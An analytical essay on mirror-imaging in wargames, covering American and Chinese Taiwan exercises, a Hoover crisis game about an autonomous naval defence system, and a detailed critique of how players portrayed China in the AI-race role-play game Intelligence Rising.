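During another game, Pentagon observers took Sullivan aside and asked, "How much better are you than Red would be in a real fight?" He said that his team was probably better, because it understood Blue as well as it understood Red. He could have taken over as Blue commander on the spot. The observers seemed happy with this.

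A red cell made up of Americans is useful for testing an American plan, since a plan that survives an unusually well-informed enemy should survive an ordinary one. It is more worrying as a portrait of China. Sherman Kent's estimators went wrong over Cuba by assuming that Khrushchev read the American mood as accurately as they did. American players can hardly avoid the same assumption, because they can't set aside what they know about how American officers think. Even if they have mastered Chinese doctrine, they may portray Chinese commanders as understanding the United States better than they do.

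Military specialists may also fail to account for politicians. Sullivan describes a game in which a senior political appointee played the American president. The blue team wanted to strike Red's installations at once and was surprised when he stopped to think. Afterwards, half joking, he apologized to the planners for the delay and said they had asked him to make the most consequential decision any president would ever make, to attack a nuclear-armed country. Sullivan concludes that games need people who understand how decisions are made across the American government and among its allies. A Chinese leader would presumably hesitate too, so a red cell of military analysts needs someone to portray that hesitation.

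Even a government's own staff can misjudge its leader. In 1982 American officials ran an exercise called Ivy League, which simulated a Soviet nuclear attack, once with a stand-in president and once with Ronald Reagan as himself. Reagan wanted to manage the crisis from the White House, so he upset his own officials' plans by refusing to board the aircraft meant to keep him alive.

### When Blue does not believe Red

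Sullivan describes informal pressure on the Red commander, though he does not say that anyone ever ordered him to let Blue win. Blue players dismiss a move because it "would never happen", or complain that Red "cheated". The Red commander has to explain his reasoning tactfully and with good humour, because the game is for Blue's education and a commander who cannot do this may ruin it. A commander in that position might well hold back a move that he expects nobody to accept.

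Organisers can also overrule Red. Millennium Challenge 2002 was a large American wargame intended to validate a new way for the armed services to fight together. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red and exposed serious flaws in the concept. By Sullivan's account, the command running the game decided that this could never happen, started again and heavily restricted what Red could do, which led to a public relations disaster.

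Once the organisers had told Red what it could not do, a Blue victory could show only that the concept worked against an enemy who behaved as they wished. They had assumed that Red would fight the war they had prepared for, and the restart made this a rule of the game. There can still be decent reasons to restart a game, since officers who lose on the first day learn nothing about the rest of their plan, and ending a large exercise early is expensive.

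Van Riper's version was not necessarily the faithful one. He was an American general who knew American forces from a long career, so the Pentagon observers' question applies to him as much as to Sullivan. Millennium Challenge is good evidence that the concept had weaknesses, but we can't infer much from it about what any particular foreign government would have done with them.

Sullivan borrows three conditions for a useful red cell from Micah Zenko, a writer on red teams. Blue has to accept that it may have a weakness, recruit the best Red players it can find, and let them report truthfully. The Japanese government met the second condition in 1941. That August, young officials and officers at its Total War Research Institute told the prime minister that Japan might win some early battles against the United States but would run out of resources and lose. Most of the ministers who took part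 in a second game agreed with them, but the government ignored the result and attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

### Twenty-five people plan for Beijing

In many American wargames about Taiwan, China opens with a surprise strike on American forces, as Japan did at Pearl Harbor. Michaels and Williams suspected that this was an American idea of what China would do, so they designed a game to look at the problem from the Chinese side. *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (Michaels and Williams, 2025) describes the game, in which 25 people spent two days at Syracuse University in August 2025 planning China's campaign. They included academics, policy analysts and former officials of the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the British Cabinet Office. About half were experts on the Chinese armed forces or the Communist Party.

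The organisers gave them questions that they thought a Chinese planner would have to answer. How much force would make Taiwan surrender without bringing in the United States? What terms would Taipei accept? How would Beijing get from military action to political control of the island? Three plans caused the most debate:

- a limited missile barrage followed by an ultimatum, with no invasion;
- a gradual escalation that stops short of attacking American forces;
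- an assault that cripples American forces at the outset and leaves Taiwan isolated.

Most participants had expected the surprise strike, but when they tried to plan as Beijing, they saw little sense in it. If China left American and Japanese forces alone, neither country was certain to fight. The plan they found most plausible combined precision strikes on Taiwan's military infrastructure with generous surrender terms, including local autonomy and the survival of democratic institutions. They worried that nobody in Taiwan would believe such an offer after Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong. Michaels and Williams conclude that American planners should give more weight to options short of invasion and study Taiwan's political weaknesses as well as its possible landing sites.

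They also offer an explanation for the surprise strike based on game design. An American administration would have great difficulty starting a war with China if nobody had attacked American forces, so designers who want to see the two sides fight tend to have the Chinese shoot first. The strike then looks like a judgement about how Beijing would behave, even though the designers included it for convenience.

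A tabletop exercise two months later shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Fifteen academics, military officers, congressional staff and think-tank experts played out a nuclear conflict between the United States and China in the Pacific for the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington. By the foundation's account, China struck American bases and naval forces, launched cyberattacks on American and allied ports, and asked Russia for more bomber patrols near Alaska. These players were not obviously less expert than the ones at Syracuse. But an exercise about nuclear war requires the two countries to be fighting, so its designers may have made China's most important choice, whether to fight, before play began.

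The Syracuse questions pushed participants in the other direction. Participants had to work out how much force Beijing could use "without triggering U.S. intervention." That wording implied that Beijing wanted to avoid intervention, so a recommendation to bomb American bases would have been surprising. Michaels and Williams concede that the participants had their own biases, may have overcorrected for American misunderstandings, and had no access to classified Chinese plans.

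### The critique from Vermilion

The harshest response came from Vermilion, a site that writes about the Chinese military. Its *Struggling Through the Problem Set* reprints the article and argues with it almost paragraph by paragraph. Vermilion first denies that the exercise was unusual, saying that American red teams routinely try to think like Communist Party leaders and that many have attempted a campaign that keeps the United States out.

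Michaels and Williams thought that the surprise strike reflected American habits of mind. Vermilion says the same of gradual pressure, calling it the "very Washington-centric view" of a power that wants to preserve the status quo while balancing Asia against Europe. Vermilion argues that a Chinese leadership that had decided to use force would gain from using as much as possible at once, as it did in Korea in 1950, India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. The party has tried to win Taiwan by political means since 1949 with little success, which Vermilion believes is why it built up its armed forces.

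The historical cases are less decisive than they look. They bear on how hard China would hit Taiwan, but the Syracuse participants were mainly arguing about whether it would also hit the Americans, who were the opponent only in Korea. In India and Vietnam, China attacked in force and then withdrew within weeks, so a heavy first attack can have a limited aim. Vermilion also cites Japan's Pacific campaign as a case where the aggressor should have struck harder at the start, but it is as good an example of the danger of bringing the United States into a war.

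Vermilion is more convincing about what happens after the first missiles land. The strikes would have to get through Taiwan's dense air defences, and the fighting would look much like the start of an invasion. Beijing would struggle to convince officials in Washington that it only meant to deliver an ultimatum. The Syracuse participants thought the message would be clear, but Michaels and Williams mention no opposing team that had to interpret it. Vermilion points out that no one from Taiwan seems to have been there either, although the plan depends on how the Taiwanese respond.

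In Green's terms, the Syracuse exercise was closer to role thinking than to simulated interaction, because twenty-five people considered how Beijing sees the dispute but no opposing players responded to them. Adding a few players for Taipei and Washington in a second room would have shown whether those players interpreted the barrage as an ultimatum, but not whether Beijing would choose the barrage.

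Some of Vermilion's other objections draw on specialist knowledge. Michaels and Williams treat political interference in the Chinese chain of command as a weakness that would make Beijing cautious. Vermilion calls this an "Americanism" and argues that political commissars, the party's representatives in military units, may make the forces more effective. It also objects to the common remark that China has not fought a major war since 1979, because China was still mounting division-sized offensives against Vietnam in 1988. Some participants thought that time favoured Beijing, partly because younger Taiwanese lack their parents' hostility to communism. Vermilion answers that polls show young Taiwanese are less attached to the mainland than their elders.

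Each side accuses the other of thinking like Americans, and both include people who know China well, so the accusation is not enough to tell which side is right. Vermilion ends by asking for an invitation to the next game, which seems sensible.

### The Hoover Institution's crisis game

Stanford University's Hoover Institution runs a game about whether to switch on an AI-enabled weapon during a crisis. In the version with the most data, the players act for the United States. Their briefing, *U.S.‐PRC Crisis Simulation*, is set in 2026. Washington announces missiles and other arms for Taiwan, along with up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers. China holds exercises that look like a rehearsal for invasion, and an American aircraft carrier and its escorts sail towards the Taiwan Strait. Boats of China's maritime militia crowd a damaged American destroyer and fire on a helicopter with light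 weapons, though nobody is hurt.

The American commander asks permission to use a new system that links all the ships' defences, tells friend from foe and decides which targets to fire on first. It can fire by itself or leave the final decision to a human, known as keeping a "human in the loop". The players learn that the system is 25–30% more effective when it acts alone, and that nobody has used it in a crisis. They play deputies of cabinet members and other senior officials, and advise a president who wants, in order of priority, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

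*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with language models. The organisers randomly assigned each team a more or less accurate weapon system and a crew with more or less training on it. In the second move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon, whatever the team had advised, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The organisers then randomly had China either try to escalate or try to preserve the status quo, and the teams chose a response.

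China's posture had a detectable effect on what the human teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. The comparison is imperfect, because accuracy and training could affect the first move, while posture could affect the second. Still, experts who had been told a good deal about a new weapon reacted more to how the organisers portrayed China than to the weapon's specifications. Nobody played China in these sessions, and a paragraph in a script set out its behaviour.

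A team's temperament also mattered. Of the teams that took aggressive actions in the first move, about 94% took them in the second, compared with 65% of those that had first tried to calm things down. These teams all played the American side, but if the same holds for people playing China, a hawkish group will portray China as hawkish throughout the game.

### The same game from the Chinese side

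In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), the Vox correspondent Joshua Keating describes a wargame he joined in Washington in the autumn of 2025, in which players took China's part. His group of congressional-style staffers and China specialists, from both political parties, played vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. The organisers had kept the plot of an existing scenario and mostly swapped the countries' roles.

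| | American side (Lamparth and colleagues) | Chinese side (Keating) |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Senior officials advising the president | Vice chairs advising Xi |
| Who asks to use the system | Commander of the carrier group | Commander of the naval strike force |
| What players know about it | High or low accuracy, high or low crew training | 95% accurate in tests, never used in combat |
| What goes wrong | It misfires and causes Chinese casualties | It fires on an American ship and kills Americans |
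| What follows | China escalates or keeps to the status quo | American patrols with Taiwan's navy, and talk of an alliance |

Keating's group argued, then decided to turn the system on with a human in the loop, but it still malfunctioned. According to Keating's article, every group in the game kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

One explanation is mirror-imaging. Americans have argued for years about keeping humans in control of weapons, and Washington staffers would bring that debate into their play as China. The other is that the two governments have the same incentives here. A commander of any nationality has reason to distrust an untested machine that could start a war with a nuclear power. If so, the Americans portrayed the Chinese faithfully even while following their own instincts.

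Some Chinese evidence supports the second explanation. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports that the armed forces' official newspaper has insisted for years that machines may sort data and draft options while final authority stays with a human commander. Xi also agreed with Joe Biden, then US president, that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Neither fact settles what Chinese leaders would do with a ship's defences under fire, and Lim doubts that the newspaper's promise will hold. But the position the players gave China would not seem strange to its own officers.

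The American players may still have had different reasons from China's. In the interview *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating says that people still see automation as a form of escalation because it gives up some control. A former head of American nuclear forces told him that if North Korea automated its launches, he would recommend a much more aggressive nuclear posture. The Chinese newspaper, as Lim summarises it, argues that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Both are reasons to reject full automation, but they could lead to different decisions if circumstances changed. If full automation could be kept secret, a leader worried only about provoking the other side might accept it, while one who wanted a particular officer to be answerable would still refuse. A leadership that distrusted its own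 officers might prefer full automation.

The game's design makes the result even harder to interpret. The players could leave the system off, use it with a human in the loop or let it run alone, and the second option is an obvious compromise for any committee, particularly a bipartisan one. The Chinese brief closely followed the American one, down to the commander's request and the type of weapon, so it left out any real difference in how the two governments handle such a request. Because Keating had agreed not to name or quote the other players, readers cannot tell whether the China specialists argued from Chinese practice or from common sense.

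Shared incentives seem the more likely explanation for the choice, because that explanation fits the Chinese military's public statements and assumes only ordinary caution. But the session is weak evidence for it, since mirror-imaging would have produced the same result. A better test would use a decision on which the two governments are known to differ, or give the same brief to retired Chinese officers.

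### What area experts can and cannot supply

Area experts are most obviously useful for facts and precedents, such as what commissars do, how China began its earlier wars, or what young people in Taiwan tell pollsters. They can also spot a brief that gives Beijing an American committee structure. Organisers sometimes have few such experts to choose from. In a Taiwan News opinion piece, a writer who had attended American military schools at every level complains that none of them taught an adversary's strategy competently, which makes mirror-imaging worse. The US Army War College now makes at least some students practise taking China's point of view. Before a three-day wargame on a Chinese invasion, they had to develop options for seizing Taiwan, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal.

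Experts cannot report what Xi has decided or what his advisers tell him. Even those who know the published doctrine thoroughly must guess whether the leadership would follow it in a crisis, as Kent's Soviet specialists did with Khrushchev.

China experts also disagree about how Beijing would act. At Syracuse, some participants thought a blockade would put steadily increasing pressure on Taiwan, while others thought it would invite the US Navy to intervene or give Taiwan time to prepare. On timing, some argued that China had to move this decade, before the military balance shifted, some that the date depended on Xi's age, and others that Beijing could afford to wait. An organiser who invites one expert gets one of these answers, and the other players can't know that a different expert would have given another. Michaels and Williams deserve credit for publishing the disagreements. Organisers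 could go further by running the same scenario twice, with Chinese leaders who feel short of time in only one of the runs.

When experts do agree, they may have learned from the same people. According to an essay on nuclear wargames in War on the Rocks, players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk, formed by their careers and cultures, that might never come out in an interview. Most of the Syracuse group reversed their assumption about China's first move within two days, without any new evidence from Beijing. The new view may have been better, but a group that can change its opinion so much through discussion alone doesn't hold that opinion firmly.

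Professional red cells can also distort the intelligence they rely on. Sullivan writes that playing the enemy has made him a better intelligence analyst and given him insights that reports alone never could. Some of those insights must concern how the enemy would fight, and he gained them by watching American colleagues pretend to be the enemy. If analysts use such insights in their next assessment, and the next red cell studies that assessment, both groups can gradually come to mistake a habit of American players for a fact about China.

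### The Chinese military's complaint about its own games

Chinese officers have apparently found the same fault in their own wargames. According to T2COM (2026), the US Army command responsible for training, China's armed forces reverse the American colours and call the enemy "Blue" because their own predecessor was the Red Army. They have used opposing forces in some form since 1975 and began setting up dedicated units for this in 2014.

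Sullivan quotes Shen Jinlong, a rear admiral who ran the Chinese navy's command college in Nanjing and later commanded the whole navy, as saying that the two sides in the college's games "were like twins". The players representing the United States had the same organisation, equipment, fighting style and even operational thinking as the Chinese side. The college set up a Blue Team Center to correct this.

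Sullivan takes the Shen quotation from Martinson (2024), *The PLA Navy’s Blue Team Center Games for War*, an American specialist's account of the centre, so English readers have Shen's words in translation and at second hand. *The wargaming signalling paradox* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Chinese military sources acknowledged mirror-imaging as recently as 2017, including the use of Chinese methods to simulate adversaries. This too is an English summary of Chinese writing, and it may describe the same complaints, so the two reports should not count as independent confirmation.

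Ruzic, who works for the arms company BAE Systems, believes the problem persists. He points to a simulation published by Beijing researchers in June 2025, in which a drone swarm had a 90% chance of success against air defences like Taiwan's. The defenders followed fixed rules and could not adapt. This is a serious flaw in the model, but it is weaker evidence of mirror-imaging than Shen's remark, because a defender that never learns is no more like a Chinese commander than a Taiwanese one.

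The navy's efforts since then look substantial. *One Force, Two Force, Red Force, Blue Force* (Dahm, 2024) describes special training units that play the enemy and companies that build equipment and virtual environments for them. Martinson reports that the experts in Nanjing sometimes wear opposing-force uniforms during wargames. The centre's director, Gong Jia, wants to understand how American commanders think at the campaign level and above. Those higher levels extend to the president, and the Syracuse participants expected Chinese strategists to pay at least as much attention to whether the United States would fight as to the forces it would use.

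## Intelligence Rising: what Western players had China do in 43 games

Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about a race to build very advanced AI, has mostly attracted people who know about AI, whereas the players in the defence wargames knew a great deal about armed forces and some knew China well. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had the idea for the game after visiting Oxford in 2017, where he joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI that "did not end well", according to CSER's project description, *Intelligence Rising*.

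The fullest account of how people play the game is *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025). Three of them ran 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. In their experience, players portrayed the Chinese government as steadier than the American one and at least as careful about AI safety. The Chinese state and its technology company behaved almost as a single team, and the state often took the company over. After almost 200 hours of games, the three had become more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race.

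A game partly caused this big change of mind, so it matters why China behaved as it did in the games. The players may have captured something true about the country. They may have attributed their own worries about AI to Beijing, which would be mirror-imaging. Or the rules and the facilitators' rulings may have pushed anyone playing China towards the same behaviour.

### How the game works

A standard game has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). Each round covers two years, and a session of about four hours reaches the 2030s. In every round, each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, from a treaty to a blockade. It also assigns its AI researchers to projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which discoveries make others possible.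 Teams commit to their choices without seeing anyone else's, and may keep some of them secret. The white cell, often just one facilitator, then decides what each action achieves, often by rolling dice, and tells the players how the world has changed.

Each team has a budget and scores for military power, cyber power and "soft power", or influence. Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that introduces players to the game, gives two ways to win. A team can get one of its scores three points above the next highest and keep that lead for a full turn, or it can safely develop a "transformative" AI. Everyone loses if anybody develops such an AI without enough safety measures, or if a score for global stability falls to zero.

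The guidance on playing a role is much shorter. The slides tell players to "try to embody the character and act as they may act". In the first round, players have ten minutes to get into character, agree on a strategy and choose their actions. The slides don't describe what Beijing wants or fears, and they say participants are there because of their background in developing or regulating AI.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an earlier version of the game that gave players more help. It had eight named roles, including China's president and minister of national defence, and information sheets on each character and organisation. Players were to pursue their role's goals within real-world constraints, but not to play too conservatively. As a rule of thumb, one in ten of their actions should be something they thought had a 10% chance of happening.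 This is a sensible way to produce a realistic proportion of surprises, provided that the player can roughly judge how likely a Chinese president is to take a given action.

Avin and colleagues justify the method partly by citing Green and Armstrong's experiments, in which participants role-played disputes. However, people close to some of those disputes had checked the players' briefs.

In the post *AGI development role-playing game*, one player describes a home-made variant. For each group, the organisers write secret goals, resources and weaknesses that "should resemble real life". Listing weaknesses is useful because it makes the players for Beijing consider what their government would find difficult, but it also gives the organisers' own picture of China more influence over the game.

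### Who played, and what the facilitators wrote down

Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The other eight were fully remote. Five were conference games with 20 to 60 people, all at events for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible and often work on risks from AI. The rest were run for existing groups, such as university courses, think tanks, student societies, AI companies and two insurers. These games usually had 8 to 12 participants, in teams of two or three.

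Gruetzemacher and colleagues recorded the participants' expertise in AI. In at least 10 games, more than half the participants worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so, and 14 more games had at least a couple of people from one of these groups. They count this expertise as a source of realism, which is reasonable for the parts of the game that concern AI, but they give no similar figures for knowledge of China.

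The facilitators had trained in the history and philosophy of science, computer science, and management information systems. The relevant experience they list includes AI forecasting and research on catastrophic risk, but no work on Chinese politics. The article also doesn't mention any China expert who played, wrote briefs or advised on the rulings.

The evidence from the games is mostly what the facilitators remembered. They filled in a report form for 17 of the 43 games and wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, reminded each facilitator of the forms they had completed. The facilitators separately listed their answers to three broad questions, including which storylines recurred, and then grouped the answers together. Working separately was a good precaution, but the three had been sharing lessons for years,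 so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

The people who ran the game also helped design it and wrote the article, and they acknowledge "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". The article is, as they say, a set of reflections.

But the format makes it hard to find out why players portrayed China as they did. The article describes things as happening in "most games" or "quite a few", without counting how often China took over a company or won. It also doesn't compare the different groups of participants, which could have been very informative. If employees of an insurance company had portrayed Beijing as less safety-minded than effective altruists did, the players' own concerns would be the likely reason.

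### A steadier government than the American one

The facilitators describe China as relatively rational and consistent in reducing the gravest risks from AI, and typically more responsible and predictable than the United States. Part of this difference comes from the game's election rule. Every two turns, or four years of game time, the United States holds an election, which the facilitator settles with dice after considering things like unemployment, unrest and foreign interference. If the presidency changes hands, the American players have to play as the new president, and they often drop agreements the previous one made.

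Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention no comparable rule for China. China does not hold competitive national elections, so leaving them out is correct. But a game can cover 10 to 14 years, long enough for a leader to fall ill, a succession to go badly or a faction to turn against the official AI policy. If dice rolls can disrupt only one of the two governments, the other will look more stable no matter who plays it.

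The comparison also depends on how people played the Americans. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive and tended to end badly for the world. Players differed widely in how they portrayed the new president, which the facilitators took as a sign of how uncertain the real outcome would be. It may equally mean that the players did not know how to play a Republican. The article says the participants tended to be young, educated and affluent people in Europe and North America, but does not report their politics. If many of them disliked Republican presidents, some of the disruption may have been caricature, which would have made China look responsible by comparison.

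In 2025 Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the facilitators, told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*) that a change of government in Washington strongly affects how the race goes, and that this was already happening in real life. He may well be right about American politics, but that is no evidence that Beijing would stay calm. The games cannot provide such evidence either, because nothing in them regularly tests how Beijing would react.

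Organisers could test this by running some games without the election and others in which a dice roll occasionally replaces China's leader. If players still made China the steadier of the two, the rule would not be the explanation.

### Careful about AI safety

The facilitators saw players for the Chinese government prioritize "aligned" AI, meaning systems that reliably do what their makers intend. These players assigned researchers to safety work, or had Tencent do so, and raised safety with American companies. The facilitators reported that China was at least as diligent as the United States, and that both governments behaved more responsibly than the companies.

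Mirror-imaging is an obvious possible explanation here. The game spread by word of mouth among groups interested in AI strategy and AI risks, so many of the people who played China probably already cared about these subjects. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, which, according to the article, could reflect a player's personal bias or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. A Western AI researcher who plays China and starts a safety programme may be doing what they would like every government to do.

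The rules encourage the same choice, because everyone loses if an unsafe system appears and building a safe one is a way to win. A player who knew these rules and nothing about China would have good reason to pursue safety research. The game is also partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and the facilitator describes those risks as they grow.

However, neither explanation accounts for how people played the companies. These players came from the same groups and faced the same collective defeat, yet they were more likely to cut corners near the end. Players evidently adjusted their behaviour to their role. This makes simple mirror-imaging less convincing, since people who gave every role their own values would have made Alphabet as careful as China.

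The comparison shows a difference between governments and companies. On safety, players had China behave much like the United States, or somewhat better, and the election rule may account for some of that advantage. The players may have believed that governments in general worry more about public dangers. If so, they were applying that belief to China and didn't need a view of China in particular. Whether the real Chinese government would be this careful has to be judged from its own record.

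Players for Beijing supported safety research when it was one use of their resources among several, but the games include no example of them giving up a lead for it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait, and no team waited because of imminent safety concerns.

In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize the factories that make the most advanced chips. It sometimes attacked when American companies raced ahead and neglected safety. The facilitators' examples of play also include Beijing bribing Chinese nationals at Western AI companies to hand over secrets.

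This combination is what one might expect from players who know a lot about AI and follow China mainly in the news, although a government could care about AI safety and still do all this, and could even attack a reckless lab out of that concern. The players gave Beijing views on AI safety that many of them held themselves, and had it do what Western newspapers warn about on Taiwan and espionage. So a single portrayal may contain mirror-imaging on one subject and caricature on another, and calling the whole portrayal "responsible" obscures that difference.

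### The state and the company as one team

At the start of each game, the facilitator presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but they rarely stayed separate. Players from both spent most of their turns at the same table planning their actions together, although nobody had told them to. American companies usually sided with the US government too, but they often wanted favourable regulation in return, and they acted without their government's knowledge much more often than the Chinese company did.

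The rules explain this finding less than any other. The American and Chinese sides had the same basic structure of one government and one company, but players behaved differently on each, probably because of what they believed about the two countries. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the belief is correct, writing that the Chinese state interferes in private firms more often and that the firms represent its interests.

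The games can't confirm this, because players who had only heard that Chinese companies obey the party would have played them the same way. Even if real Chinese companies are much more obedient than American ones, a Tencent that never argues with Beijing over money, data or which projects get its best engineers could still be a caricature.

Unfamiliarity may also have contributed. The facilitators noticed that players were less comfortable playing Chinese actors, including companies. A player who has no idea what Tencent's chief executive wants can easily ask the Chinese government team. Two teams that are unsure of their roles may merge for reassurance, and to a facilitator this would look like the company obeying the government.

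A more detailed role brief could distinguish between these possibilities. Organizers could give half the Chinese company teams a page on how their interests differ from the government's, written by someone who has worked in the Chinese technology industry. If those teams still joined the government team, their choice would reflect a more considered belief about who holds power in China. If they bargained with the government instead, that would mean earlier players had formed a single Chinese team largely because they had little other information.

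### Taking over the company

Both governments tried to bring companies under control late in the game. The United States usually ended up with some form of partnership that let the company make the final decision to deploy, while China more often nationalised companies completely.

The facilitators' rulings explain much of this. Facilitators treated nationalisation as acceptable in China and unacceptable in the West. When the American team tried it, the facilitator would require an extra check to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. The article describes no such obstacle for China. It also reports that facilitators differed in how they ruled on nationalisation attempts.

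The rulings reflect a real difference, since the Chinese party-state does have more ways to make a company comply. But the facilitators also had to decide how much a takeover would set China back, and they seem to have settled on very little. They could have ruled that seizing Tencent drove away its investors and best researchers, or put officials in charge who did not understand the technology. Players learn what the facilitator will allow, so once a takeover has succeeded with little harm to China, an experienced team playing China has good reason to try it again.

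The report forms did not record attempts separately from results. An attempt shows what the players thought Beijing would do, and its success shows what the facilitator thought would happen. Because the article mixes the two, its finding that China readily nationalised its companies partly repeats an assumption its authors made.

That assumption affected the rest of the game, because nationalising Baidu could raise China's cyber power enough to give it a decisive advantage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also write that China generally had more success working towards safe advanced AI at home, largely because it could nationalise its companies most easily. China's good safety record therefore depends partly on the same rulings.

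In line with this, they recommend that governments look into nationalising AI companies early, and suggest that the United States may need new legislation or the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry in the interest of national defence. There are other arguments for such preparation, including the danger of nationalising in a hurry. But these games are weak evidence that nationalisation makes AI safer, because they made it easy for one of the two countries, where it then went well.

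### How well players knew their parts

The facilitators, who had watched people play for years, had doubts about the portrayals. Many players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were much more comfortable portraying Western actors than China or Chinese AI companies. The facilitators add that it isn't clear whether more confident players are more accurate. Research by Eyal and her colleagues gives some reason to think they may not be, since the couples it tested greatly overestimated how well they knew each other's opinions. Players who feel uneasy about portraying Beijing might at least consider what they don't know.

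American participants had trouble even with American presidents. When an election changed the party in power, they were not good at switching quickly from a Democrat to a Republican or the other way round. These players had lived under presidents of both parties, read about them constantly and probably had relatives who voted for each. If they still found it hard, one should not expect them to do better with a Chinese leader whose private discussions nobody publishes. (The comparison is a little unfair to them. Changing character in the middle of a game is harder than playing one president from the start, and the person in the Chinese seat never had to do it.)

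The facilitators knew American politics well enough to recognise a poor portrayal of a Republican, but they would have been much more likely to miss a poor portrayal of Xi Jinping. Avin and colleagues describe a discussion after each game in which players can dispute how someone chose an action or how the facilitator resolved it, and they call this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases. It works only if someone in the room knows enough to object, and AI researchers who will notice an implausible technical breakthrough may not notice that a Politburo meeting is unrealistic.

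The article does judge the realism of the portrayals at one point, where it says that races led to last-minute negotiations more often when players portrayed Chinese or American leaders more realistically. It does not say how the authors measured realism. They must have compared the players with their own idea of how a Chinese leader behaves. They also used that idea in their rulings, so a player who shared it would have seemed realistic and had an easier time.

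They also report that players became better at confidently portraying the various actors over the years, as their knowledge of AI risk grew. Knowing more about AI would make it easier to talk fluently in any role, but it would not make a player's portrayal of the Chinese government more faithful.

### Growing more accepting of a Chinese lead

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe themselves as residents of Britain and the United States who are strongly committed to Western values. Through running the game, they have "grown more accepting of the notion of China 'winning' an AI race", especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. Their first reason is that when China won, the players had often also reduced the safety risks as far as possible. Their second is that losing a race while keeping one's autonomy and values is far better than a global catastrophe.

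Few people would dispute the second reason, and nobody needs a game to reach it. People disagree about whether the West would face that choice. A Chinese lead would be the safer option only if Beijing were more careful than the likely alternative and left other countries alone afterwards.

The games' support for the first condition has another weakness, besides who played China. American companies have an advantage in AI talent, so they tended to get ahead when both governments stayed out, and safety often suffered. China was more competitive when its government was heavily involved. China would therefore be more likely to win in games where a government had taken charge, and government control, whether American or Chinese, may be what made the AI safer.

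One could test this by comparing the games that China won with games in which Washington had taken similar control of American companies. There may be too few of those American cases, because the facilitators' own rulings made nationalisation difficult for the US. The facilitators also do not report how many games China won, so "often" could mean only a few.

The second condition is mostly outside the game. Play generally ends when a team develops the most advanced AI, and the facilitator then rolls dice to determine whether it is safe and narrates the ending. A player for Beijing therefore never has to decide whether to keep a promise to a country that can no longer enforce it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask what would stop China from breaking an agreement once it had won. They answer that it would take very strong technical and institutional safeguards, along with unprecedented cooperation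 on sensitive national security technology.

Players agreed to slow AI development or pursue it jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research resources chose to cheat. The authors' greater acceptance of a Chinese lead depends most on this kind of agreement.

The facilitators also concluded that before anyone deploys an AI that would give one side overwhelming power, states need credible assurances that they will keep their autonomy. This conclusion is more reliable than the previous one, and it would make sense even if every portrayal of Beijing had been wrong. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to prevent it from deploying its AI. The attacker was sometimes China with Tencent and sometimes the United States with an American company, so the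 result depends less on how well anyone portrayed China. The rules encourage such attacks by allowing a single team to win, but a real government might also fear for its survival if a rival were about to gain that much power.

The game itself may have changed the facilitators' opinion of the real China. They understood the game's limits better than anyone, but they had spent years watching players portray a fairly reasonable China. Someone who plays for one afternoon sees less of that portrayal but is also less aware of the game's limits. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration, so officials could be the next people to form an impression of Beijing this way.

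CSER describes an evaluation that uses surveys before and after play, observation during the game and the facilitator's assessment. The *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) of Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, says that it had yet to publish its findings formally and that a paper on players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour was in preparation. No such evaluation seems to have appeared by December 2026. It would measure how the game affects players, and could not establish whether they had portrayed anyone accurately. But the surveys could easily include a few questions about what participants expect from the Chinese government, asked before and after they watch someone play it.

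Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to design and run such games, and to compare results from other parts of the world. Technology Strategy Roleplay was already testing multilingual formats in Britain and the EU, and hoped to recruit facilitators in several regions. The most informative session would have Chinese participants in all four teams and a facilitator who knows both countries. If these players portrayed the US as calm and careful about safety, but gave Beijing quarrelling ministries and Tencent its own secrets, that would suggest people see foreign governments as simpler than their own.

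## How players portray AI companies, and what the companies have done

Participants in Intelligence Rising knew more about American AI companies than about the Chinese government, since many were familiar with the industry and the companies publish far more about their plans than Chinese leaders do. They still portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how the companies behaved in the game.

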